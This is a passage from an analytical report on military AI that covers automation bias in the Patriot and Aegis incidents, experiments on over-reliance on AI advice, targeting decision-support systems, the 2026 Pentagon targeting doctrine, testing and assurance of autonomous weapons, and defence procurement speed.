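Ilachinski's complaint is fair, but he doesn't fill the gap himself. He argues that trust has no absolute measure, since it grows or shrinks as an operator works with a system, and that people can at best compare one system with another. That is probably true of trust as an attitude. What an operator does is easier to measure, because each piece of advice is right or wrong and she either follows it or doesn't:

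| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Possible algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Possible automation bias | Correct rejection |

A single case of an operator following wrong advice is only possible evidence of automation bias, since even a careful operator sometimes does this when the system is nearly always right. A high rate of such errors is better evidence. Trainers can measure the rate in an exercise, where they know the right answers, but a staff at war may never find out whether the system's advice was right.

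### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known military example of automation bias involves the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. An operator has to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. A high risk of error was acceptable for Safeguard because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot operates lower, in more crowded airspace, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to work through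 every step. The Army came out of the war very confident in Patriot, although scientists later disputed how well it had performed. The Army then gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, so the rules allowed the Patriot crew to fire in self-defence.

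After that, commanders kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so they could check each target again before firing. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted only to prepare, but with the batteries in automatic mode, any launcher that became ready would fire at once. One launcher fired, and its missile reached the area, switched on its seeker, and found the F-18.

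The officer had the authority to hold fire, but did not know, or forgot under pressure, what the order would do. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned in a 1992 paper about using the automatic mode, and a member of the investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

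Requiring a person to approve each shot would not have been enough to prevent the 2003 incidents. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system was in semi-automatic mode in some of them, and a person confirmed the shot. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. In Breaking Defense (2017), Scharre describes an inattentive human in the loop as "the illusion of human judgment".

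Hawley also doubts that training alone can solve the problem, because people are bad at watching a system that almost never goes wrong. The general who asked for his help after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who has been watching passively has to work out what is going on before she can intervene, and in missile defence she may have only seconds.

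### The Navy's approach with Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system tracks and shoots down aircraft and missiles much as Patriot does, and it can also fire without human input. Kahn and her co-authors compare the two because the Army and Navy used such similar systems so differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said Patriot training consisted of rote drills. In the Navy, several qualified sailors work to identify each radar track, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may be faulty.

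The Navy's approach has failed too. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis computer had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. More reliance on the computer would have saved the airliner. The crew were fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before.

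The comparison is useful, but it can't show which service's approach was safer, because the accidents happened 15 years apart in different wars and we don't know how many aircraft each system tracked. The Navy manual also dates from three years after the *Vincennes* accident, so it is weak evidence of how the Navy trained its sailors beforehand.

In *Machine Failing* (2024), which covers both the *Vincennes* and the Patriot shootdowns, Jeffrey Ding attributes the Patriot's malfunction to a disconnect between the soldiers who used the system and the contractors who wrote its software. He argues that a better organisational culture in the Army would not have prevented the malfunction, though he accepts that human error played a part. His account is largely compatible with Hawley's, since Ding explains why the system produced a false track and Hawley explains why people acted on it.

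Ding's argument is harder to reconcile with Lauren Kahn's claim in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Perry World House, 2025) that the primary risks of military AI lie in how people use it and over-rely on it, and that it is a myth that they lie in the technology. But whether an operator relies on a machine too much depends partly on its design, which affects how often it is wrong and how clearly it displays what it has detected.

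After 2003 the Army added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that operators changed jobs before they became proficient. He wants crews to build trust gradually by practising on difficult cases that show them when the system fails. He would keep the automatic mode, because a crew that checked every missile in a mass attack would be overwhelmed.

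### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents show that automation bias can kill people, but not how common it is or who is prone to it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on these questions with 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Japan, Russia and China.

The participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They learned to tell the two apart by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. Then they did ten test rounds, in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at an aircraft that was partly hidden. After each answer, most participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers varied three things at random:

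- whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether the adviser had gone through extensive testing and training or was still going through it
- whether the advice was correct.

In some rounds there was no advice, as a control.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With an AI adviser, the rate depended on what Horowitz and Kahn call AI background, a combination of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to over-rely on it. Descriptions of the adviser mattered less. Calling the AI extensively tested raised switching by just under 2 percentage points.

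The curve supports their theory, but switching is only an indirect measure of automation bias, because a person who switches after correct advice has done the right thing. The task was also very hard. Participants averaged 2.65 correct out of 5 practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, so many had good reason to want advice. The top end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly.

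Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger from the earlier survey who had been to university. This time they sorted the answers into the four outcomes in the table above. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%.

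Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjustment for differences such as age and AI background. The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of trials when it was well tested and 4.6% when it wasn't, while the civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

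Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion much more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high, because the measure counts anyone who didn't switch after correct advice. That seems to include cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and an AI adviser in four of nine conditions, we'd expect about 524 trials if these cadets were included, and the reported figure is based on 516.

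The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues can't show that military training caused it. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for the earlier group. They also took the survey three years later, when AI was much more familiar.

Neither experiment was much like supervising a Patriot. The advice was wrong about half the time, whereas earlier research found that people make more of these errors with automation that is consistently very accurate. The sessions were short, so nobody had to stay alert through uneventful hours. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, while targeting software usually makes the first suggestion.

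That last difference suggests a practical remedy. A targeting staff could hide the software's label until an analyst has recorded her own, or mix in proposals that trainers know are wrong and count how many she catches. Kahn and her colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs make people verify the output independently, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. But independent checks take time, and militaries buy this software largely to save time.

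### From raw data to an approved target

Decision-support systems for targeting combine information from many sources and propose targets to a staff. Ukraine uses several, including Delta, to combine battlefield data and make recommendations. The work has roughly three stages.

The first is data fusion, in which software collects satellite images, drone video, intercepted radio signals and written reports, and works out which of them concern the same object. For example, a drone may film a truck near a wood an hour after an antenna picked up a military radio nearby. If the software wrongly matches the two, it could record a farmer's truck as carrying an enemy radio.

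Matching evidence should make an identification more certain. A standard way to calculate this uses odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of this evidence if it is a launcher}}{\text{chance of this evidence if it isn't}}$$

Suppose one object in 100 is a launcher, so the odds are 1 to 99. An alert from the image classifier in the earlier example, which has a 95% detection rate and a 2% false alarm rate, multiplies the odds by 47.5 and gives the same 32% probability as before. If the radio signal is ten times as likely near a launcher as near anything else, detecting it as well raises the probability to about 83%.

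This works only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. If the second item is instead a written report whose author relied on the same image alert, it adds nothing. The probability is still 32%, but software that treats the report as a separate source will display 83%. An officer who sees "two sources" on her screen may believe that someone has already done the independent check.

In the second stage, nomination, the software or an analyst puts the object on a list of proposed targets, often with a priority and a suggested weapon. In the third, approval, people check the identification, the danger to civilians and the legal position, and a commander decides. Automation can make the first two stages much faster without speeding up the third, so proposals pile up awaiting approval.

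### What is known about their use in war

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. They also say it cut targeting time by a factor of 100. The ratio between the two staffs is also about 100, so both figures may describe the same saving.

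In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. A staff that saves six hours on collecting data could use some of them for verification, so the speed alone doesn't show that the checks were poor. But checking a thousand proposals for five minutes each would take about 83 hours of staff time, and public accounts don't give the number of people who checked or the time they took. Reports conflict on whether Maven played any part in the Minab school strike, so the strike doesn't show whether the checks were adequate either.

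Israel's military has used a system called Gospel to help produce targets in Gaza, and has said so publicly. It has also used Lavender, which deals with people suspected of being militants. Accounts differ on what Lavender does and how carefully officers check its output.

In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

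Kahn and her co-authors think the report of approvals within seconds was probably wrong. They rely on later reporting by the *Washington Post* to argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before a strike. They make this argument only in a footnote, and it doesn't settle what happened in individual cases.

The disagreement affects what a military would have to fix. If officers approved names without checking them because they trusted the software, that is automation bias, and training or more time might help. If commanders knowingly accepted a low standard of certainty, an officer who applied it correctly wasn't biased, and better training would only have made her apply it more consistently. The military would then need to change the standard. Both explanations could be true.

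### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg obtained access to it and described the changes in a June article, which NDTV republished.

The doctrine's new chapter on the future of targeting envisages a move from "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future wars and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". Elsewhere the doctrine is more cautious, saying that forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and that commanders remain responsible for their operations whatever tools they use. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on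 decisions made with AI but does not supply any.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing present practice and the chapter concerns the future. But the official did not specify which decisions count as critical. A staff that regards putting a truck on the target list as routine could leave that step to software and still follow the policy.

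The doctrine also proposes that AI compare data from several platforms to corroborate a target. This could catch mistakes if the data are independent, but would repeat the double-counting problem if they aren't. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that they would like software to check proposed targets against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. This use of automation is promising because it gives the reviewer information from outside the system that proposed the target.

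The individual services work from the joint doctrine. The *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) describes a revision of the U.S. Air Force's targeting publication that takes 50 revised definitions from the joint publication and adds requirements on reducing harm to civilians.

If supervisors only monitored attacks that software initiated, instead of initiating each attack themselves, the attacks they had no time to check would go ahead rather than wait. An officer who can check 12 of 60 proposals an hour leaves 48 unexamined under either arrangement, but all 48 would proceed if she were only monitoring. The Pentagon could prevent this by limiting the software to as many attacks as its monitors can properly check, but it would then give up much of the speed that the doctrine is meant to gain.

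## Testing systems that adapt and meet unforeseen situations

If an officer can check only 12 of the 60 attacks that software proposes in an hour, her commander has to rely on earlier tests to judge the other 48. Those tests have to show how often the software is wrong, and under what conditions. The Pentagon calls this work "test, evaluation, verification and validation", or "testing" for short.

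Engineers verify a system by checking that it matches its specification, and validate it by checking that it does what its users need. For example, a contract might require a drone to find 95% of the missile launchers in a set of test images. A drone that does so passes verification, but it fails validation if it has to fly so low to get clear images that the enemy shoots it down.

Ilachinski argued in 2017 that the Pentagon's testing practices suited neither autonomous systems nor the department's own rules for them.

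### The V model

Engineers usually manage large systems with the "V" model, named after the shape of its diagram. They work down the left side from general aims to detailed parts, then up the right side from parts to the finished system. For a drone that hunts missile launchers, the steps might be:

1. Officers set the requirements, such as searching a valley and returning if the radio link fails.
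2. Engineers divide these requirements among the camera, the recognition software, the navigation system and the airframe.
3. They write a detailed specification for each part and build it.
4. Testers check the parts, join them together and check that they work as a unit.
5. Testers verify the whole drone against the original requirements.
6. They validate it in the surroundings where the force will use it.

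Each test has a matching specification. This works well for a bomb rack because engineers can specify how fast it must release a bomb and at what temperatures, and testers can measure whether it does.

According to Ilachinski, the model's key assumption is that engineers know on the way down everything they will need to test on the way up. For example, if testers will need to replay the drone's decisions in a simulator, someone has to specify a recording function at the start. The classic model has no provision for adding one after the programme has passed the relevant milestone.

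Autonomy undermines this assumption. Testers can check a requirement such as "return if the link fails", but they have no list of right answers for "respond sensibly to situations nobody anticipated". A neural network also leaves step 3 incomplete, because engineers give it training examples instead of a specification of what a launcher looks like.

Testing also happens too late. Testers verify the system only after engineers have put it together, when errors may cost too much to fix, and validate it at the end, when one mistaken requirement may invalidate the whole design. The Defense Science Board complained in 2012 that developers often treated autonomy software as something they could add to a vehicle later, regardless of what its sensors and processors could support. Ilachinski also cites an estimate that testing critical software for conventional systems costs seven times as much as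 developing it, and he expected testing to cost at least as much for autonomous ones.

### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The 2012 version of the directive required testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" and required weapons to work as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries". Ilachinski concluded that existing practice did not allow for such demands. He relied heavily on a Pentagon working group that had held workshops on the problem in 2013, so his evidence is mostly the judgement of the department's own specialists. He did not examine the test records of particular weapons.

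The most sensible reading of the rule on emergent behaviour is probably that testers should run a weapon in many varied situations and investigate anything odd, since nobody can write a test for something they haven't anticipated. Even if they find nothing odd, the weapon may still behave oddly later.

The current US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 keeps both demands but limits the enemy adaptations they cover to "realistic and practicable countermeasures". Scharre (2023) points out that testing and training once had to "ensure" a weapon's performance and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" in it, which he calls a softer requirement. The new wording is also more accurate, because no finite number of tests can ensure that a weapon will work. The directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence. It requires the Pentagon's research chief to oversee work on minimum thresholds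 of risk and reliability, and it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission.

### Four reasons why autonomous systems are hard to test

Ilachinski's most basic reason is the size of the state space, meaning all the combinations of conditions that a weapon might be in. Suppose only 30 yes-or-no conditions matter, such as whether it is snowing, whether the drone has a satellite signal and whether anyone is standing near the target. The number of combinations is

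$$2^{30} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824$$

Testing every combination of 30 yes-or-no conditions would take 34 years at one test a second, and each additional condition doubles the time. Even a simulator that runs a million tests a second can cover only about 20 more conditions in the same time, because $2^{20}$ is roughly a million.

Testers can skip most combinations of conditions if a fault depends on only one or two of them. Eight well-chosen tests can cover every pair of settings among 30 yes-or-no conditions. But those tests may miss a fault that appears only when snow, jamming and a low battery occur together, and the worst accidents in complex systems often happen only when several things go wrong at once.

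The second reason is that the environment is complex, and the weapon's own actions determine what it encounters next. A drone that passes a tower on the left sees a different road from one that passes it on the right. After ten such choices, a drone could have followed any of 1,024 routes. Testers therefore can't simply list the inputs in advance and check the output for each, as they might for a radio.

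Unpredictability makes testing even harder, because testers can't rule out emergent behaviour by testing each part alone. The system may also respond differently to the same situation from one run to the next. If testers need ten runs of each combination to see the range of responses, testing would take 340 years instead of 34.

Ilachinski's last reason is operator trust, which testers can't measure by examining the machine alone. An operator who knows that a scripted test will include a failure is likely to watch for it. Testers also can't speed people up the way they can speed up a simulation.

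Testing an autonomous weapon in a sample of situations is informative only if the weapon behaves similarly in the situations between them. The number of possible situations isn't enough to show that these weapons are unusually hard to test, since bridges aren't tested under every possible load either. Engineers can test a few loads and work out what happens in between, because a slightly heavier lorry bends the bridge slightly more. Similar behaviour is hard to establish for a neural network, because a change to an image too small for a person to see can make the network classify a panda as a gibbon.

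### How many trials a reliability claim takes

Since testers can't try everything, they have to estimate a failure rate from a sample. Suppose a weapon fails with probability $p$ in each trial. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than $p$, testers need enough clean trials that a weapon with that failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

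$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Failures rarer than | Trials needed without a failure | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 years |

To show with 95% confidence that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 4,740 if one trial fails. A more typical programme might manage 50 live trials. If all 50 succeed, testers can say with the same confidence only that the weapon fails less than about 5.8% of the time, or roughly once in 17 attempts.

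The trials also have to be independent and representative. Flying past the same truck 2,995 times on one sunny afternoon is closer to one trial than to 2,995. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may also be too high. A force that used the weapon 10,000 times in a war could expect about ten failures, and whether that is tolerable might depend on whether the weapon hit empty fields or buses.

### When a test result stops being valid

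A software update can invalidate all of this evidence. When engineers retrain a neural network, they may change every weight in it, so the earlier trials were in effect trials of a different program. An update that improves performance in one setting can reduce it in another. For example, extra training on drone pictures improved a detector's score on images taken from the air but lowered its score on images taken from the ground. If a developer updates the software every month and a full set of trials takes ten months, the tested version will be about ten updates behind by the time the trials end.

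Moving the weapon to a new theatre has a similar effect even if nobody touches the software. Suppose a recognition program makes one error in 1,000 attempts in the desert and one in 50 in snow. If a tenth of its missions take place in snow, the overall error rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.0029$$

which is nearly three times what the desert trials showed.

An adapting enemy is harder to allow for, because a failure rate applies only to the situations that testers sampled. A paint pattern that fools the weapon might appear by chance in one scene out of 10,000, but an enemy that discovers the pattern can paint it on every truck in its army.

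The directive deals with these problems through monitoring and retesting. After a change, testers have to check that critical safety features still work and identify any new "operating states", such as a mode in which the drone follows a vehicle. If the weapon moves between states differently, the whole system may need a new test. For example, an update might let the drone go straight from searching to attacking, when before it had to track an object first. A weapon that had senior approval also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures have changed too much.

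The directive also requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram an AI weapon with new data to correct unwanted behaviour. This is sensible in a war, where an enemy may change its camouflage in a week. But a force that retrains its weapons that quickly can't run ten months of trials first. It has to run fewer tests, on the functions most likely to have changed, and accept less confidence in the rest.

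### Measures of effectiveness

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. The working group found no agreed measures for autonomous systems, and one of the ten studies Ilachinski recommended was to develop them. He wanted measures of performance, which describe how well a system does its own job, and measures of effectiveness, which describe how much it helps a mission.

A system's performance can improve without making the force more effective. Suppose new software raises the number of targets proposed per hour from 12 to 60, with the same accuracy. Its performance has improved fivefold. If the officer can still check only 12 an hour, the number of properly checked targets hasn't changed, so the force may have gained nothing. A better measure of effectiveness might be the number of real launchers put out of action per day, reported alongside the number of civilians harmed. Measuring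 this takes more work because the result also depends on the officer, the enemy and the plan.

Ilachinski wanted measures of everything from coordination to workload that would make sense to developers, programme managers, commanders and soldiers. These would be useful, but a single measure for all these groups would have the same defect as a single level of autonomy, because a developer needs to know why the drone missed a launcher and a commander mainly needs to know how often it will miss one.

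### Building assurance in stages

The working group proposed flattening the V so that testing takes place during and between all stages of development. By the time a finished weapon reached the test range, the final trials would mostly confirm evidence that engineers had already gathered. The plan had five goals:

- requirements precise enough for software to check them for gaps and contradictions
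- evidence at every level of the design
- test results that accumulate from one stage to the next
- monitoring that constrains a weapon while it operates
- a reusable argument that links all this evidence to the claim that the weapon is safe.

This was more a research agenda than a method, and parts of it conflict. The same group warned that evidence from one autonomous system may not apply to a similar one, which limits the reuse of test results. Still, several techniques can supply parts of the evidence.

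Simulation is the cheapest way to run many trials. In a multi-agent model, each drone, vehicle and soldier is a separate piece of software that follows its own rules, so testers can watch for group behaviour that nobody programmed. Ilachinski, who works in this field, points out that these can now be the same rules that run in the real robots. The drones' decision rules then don't have to be simplified, but the simulated world still does. If the simulation makes snow too easy to see through, running a million flights won't correct the error. Testers have to compare the simulation with live flights, but they have the least real data on the rare, dangerous events they most want to simulate.

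In adversarial testing, testers deliberately try to make a system fail. If a weapon fails in one scene out of 10,000, testers who choose scenes at random need about 6,900 trials for an even chance of seeing a failure. A team that understands neural networks may find the weakness in days by altering images until the software gets them wrong. But the team's results don't show how often the weapon would fail in use, because the team chose difficult scenes. If the team finds no failures, an enemy with more ingenuity or time may still find one.

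Formal verification replaces trials with a mathematical proof. Suppose a drone's weapon-release program has five flight modes and depends on three yes-or-no conditions: whether a person has released the lock, whether the drone knows its position, and whether its time limit has passed. The program then has only 40 states, so a computer can check every one and prove that the program never arms the warhead while the lock is on. More advanced methods can prove facts about very large numbers of states without checking each one. But the proof covers only what the engineers wrote down. They can specify "never arm while the lock is on" in mathematics, but not "never attack a bus", because nobody has a mathematical definition of how a bus looks to a camera.

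A run-time monitor is a simple program that checks a more complicated one and takes over if it is about to break a limit. The monitor is much easier to test or prove correct, so a force can use it to restrict a program it doesn't fully understand. For example, a monitor might keep a drone inside a boundary. If the drone flies at 20 metres a second and needs 3 seconds to turn, it covers 60 metres in that time. If its measured position could also be wrong by 30 metres, the monitor has to act at least 90 metres before the boundary.

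A monitor can only enforce limits it can measure. Position and time are fairly easy to measure, but to recognise a wrongly chosen target, a monitor would need the same kind of recognition software that made the mistake. The monitor also needs a safe action to switch the system to. A surveillance drone can fly home, but an air-defence gun that stops firing during a missile attack leaves the ship exposed.

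In staged fielding, a force starts with a few weapons in a limited area and expands their use if they perform well. A hundred drones that each fly one mission a day would complete 2,995 missions within a month. But peacetime missions don't include an enemy who is trying to fool the drones, and in wartime the force often can't find out whether a truck it destroyed was a launcher. Good results in the desert also wouldn't justify using the weapons in a city.

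For systems that learn in use, Ilachinski wanted periodic recertification instead of a single approval. Neither he nor the working group could say how often, only that it should depend on what the system had been through. If testers recertify a weapon on a fixed yearly schedule, a fault that appears at a random time will go unnoticed for six months on average. Testing also takes much more work if each weapon learns separately, because 50 drones soon become 50 different systems. Showing that each one fails less than once in 1,000 attempts would take about 150,000 trials in total. It is much easier to stop the drones from learning in the field, collect their data, and give them all the same tested update.

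A force can combine these methods by using each for the claims it suits. It might rely on a proof for the warhead lock, a monitor for the boundary and sampled trials for target recognition. Assurance is weakest for recognition because it is the hardest part to prove correct or monitor.

### The Pentagon's guidance and testing capacity

In 2023, a National Academies committee found that the US Air Force still lacked a standard, repeatable way to test AI-enabled systems. The Pentagon has since published a good deal of guidance, and the most important document is probably its 2024 manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*. Operational testing takes place under realistic conditions with the kind of people who will use the weapon. It differs from developmental testing, which engineers use to find and fix problems while building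 the weapon.

The manual requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. Otherwise, developers could keep adjusting a network until it did well on the test images without making it better at recognising others. The independent set must also contain examples unlike the training data. This addresses the flaw in the old radar benchmark, where the same ground appeared in both the training and test images.

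Several other provisions answer complaints that Ilachinski made in 2017. Testers must:

- record emergent behaviour
- attack the system, for example by tampering with its data
- assess whether users can predict the system's actions and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- detect when incoming data start to differ from the training data
- support ways of switching a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode.

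Programme managers also have to set criteria for when a system needs retesting after it enters service. These criteria are more flexible than a fixed schedule.

The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. These exceptions are serious because designers use reinforcement learning to find rules for swarms, and generative AI includes the language models that could advise a targeting staff. Directive 3000.09 still requires rigorous testing of any weapon that contains either technology, but in December 2024 the Pentagon had no settled operational procedure for that testing.

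The Department of Defense then issued guidance on developmental testing. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) appeared in February, and a companion on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) is dated September. The Department of War says that removing human operators requires repeated evaluation as a system's abilities grow, which is close to what the working group had proposed a decade earlier. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports on a further manual for cyber testing. The office responsible for developmental testing describes the methods and tools it needs as "still emerging" in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*.

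The staff available to apply the guidance shrank over the same period. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work. The armed services run most tests, while the office approves test plans for major programmes and evaluates the results. It also wrote the 2024 manual. In May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size, after internal reviewers called some of its functions redundant.

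The services kept their own test organisations, so the cut doesn't show that any particular weapon went untested. But those organisations belong to the services that want the weapons, and the independent office now has fewer people to question their plans. The office also has more work, because AI systems need testing after every significant update as well as before they enter service. The Pentagon publishes few detailed results for its AI systems, so outsiders can't readily check whether its testers follow the new manual or how the weapons perform in tests that follow it.

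## Buying technology that changes faster than procurement

Testing is only one of the steps between a military deciding it needs a weapon and a unit being able to use it. Ilachinski's first gap is that the Pentagon takes years to complete these steps, while commercial and academic researchers may transform the technology in the meantime. As a result, the procurement process can't deliver mission-ready AI in time, which is half of his fourth gap.

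In the Cold War, the Pentagon paid for the research behind stealth aircraft, precision weapons and GPS, so it got them before its rivals did, even though it bought slowly. Ilachinski wrote that by 2017 companies were driving most of the key advances in AI and robotics. An opponent can often buy the same technology, and will have it first if it buys faster.

### From analysis of alternatives to first use

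Suppose the US Army wants a drone that finds truck-mounted missile launchers. In simplified form, the traditional path is:

1. Analysts compare ways of doing the job, such as a new drone, better software for an old one, or more satellites. This is the "analysis of alternatives".
2. Officers settle what the drone must do, and the Pentagon asks Congress for money. It starts preparing each budget about two years before it can spend any of it.
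3. Companies build prototypes of the riskiest parts, such as the recognition software.
4. Senior officials approve a formal programme, and a contractor designs the complete drone.
5. The contractor builds a small batch, and soldiers test it under realistic conditions.
6. The first unit receives enough drones, training and spare parts to use them. This is "initial operational capability".

Officials review the programme between the main stages and can stop it or send it back. This is sensible for a warship, where a design mistake may cost billions and last for 30 years. It works badly for software because the requirement goes out of date while the programme is still following it.

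According to Ilachinski, procurement took an average of 91 months (7.6 years) from first step to last, and information technology programmes averaged 81 months. At the 91-month pace, a drone programme that started in January 2017, when his report came out, would have reached its first unit in August 2024. An officer writing the drone's requirements in 2017 might have asked for a network that recognised a fixed list of vehicles, but by 2024 general-purpose models could describe objects without a predefined list.

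Ilachinski took the 91-month average from a March 2009 Defense Science Board report on buying information technology, so it is a doubtful guide to weapons in general. The 81-month average was in use by 2010, when William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, gave it as the time from a computer system's first funding to its first use, and noted that Apple had developed the iPhone in 24 months. The two averages therefore seem to differ partly because they are measured from different starting points.

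In June 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that major weapon programmes were expected to take almost 12 years to deliver an initial capability. That figure counts from the formal start of a programme, the fourth step above, so the time from the analysis of alternatives would be longer. These programmes include large ships and missiles, though, so comparing 12 years with 91 months doesn't show that procurement has slowed since 2009.

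### How fast the commercial technology moves

Ilachinski compared the pace of procurement with that of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. In 2009 researchers were just beginning to experiment with running such networks on graphics processors, and seven years later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. An average procurement would have taken nearly as long.

Another measure of the commercial pace is how often a new model takes the lead on general AI tests. If the leader changed every four months, for example, there would be about 23 leaders during a 91-month programme. A buyer who chose the best model at the start would be far behind by the end.

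Counting how often a new AI model takes the lead exaggerates how quickly a whole weapon goes out of date. A new leader may be only slightly better than the last one, and better at things like mathematics or programming, which don't help a drone recognise a launcher in snow. The leading models are also too large to run on a small drone. The engine, radio and warhead change much more slowly than the software, and a five-year-old airframe may still be good. However, the count is a reasonable argument against fixing the choice of software at the start.

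### Faster routes since 2017

Congress and the Pentagon had tried to speed up procurement many times before 2017. Ilachinski cites a 1973 complaint about weapons buying, and he credits most of the recent progress to workarounds rather than changes to the ordinary process. He also notes that Defense Science Board studies of a new process for buying information technology never explicitly mentioned autonomy.

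Several of those workarounds have since become regular routes:

| Route | How it saves time | What can still cause delay |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Unit | Describes a problem and lets companies propose existing products | Finding money to buy a successful prototype in quantity |
| Rapid prototyping | Skips much of the usual requirements process and aims for a working prototype within five years | Turning the prototype into a reliable product |
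| Software pathway | Aims for usable software within a year of the first spending, then updates at least yearly | Waiting for the vehicle that will carry the software |

The Defense Innovation Unit, originally called the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, opened in Silicon Valley in 2015. Ilachinski wasn't sure it would survive a change of president, but it did, and the Pentagon made it permanent in 2018. Congress authorised rapid prototyping in 2015, although the Pentagon mostly used it later. The software pathway dates from 2020, and in 2025 Hegseth made it the preferred route for software, including software inside weapons.

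These routes address part of Ilachinski's complaint. A yearly software update is much closer to commercial practice than a single delivery after 81 months. Five years for a prototype is a smaller improvement, since it is still about two-thirds of 91 months, and the Pentagon may not be able to afford the resulting system in large numbers. Many prototypes have failed at that point because nobody had budgeted for production two years earlier.

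### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator initiative, which was to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, by August 2025 at the latest. The systems were to be cheap enough for commanders to accept losing them.

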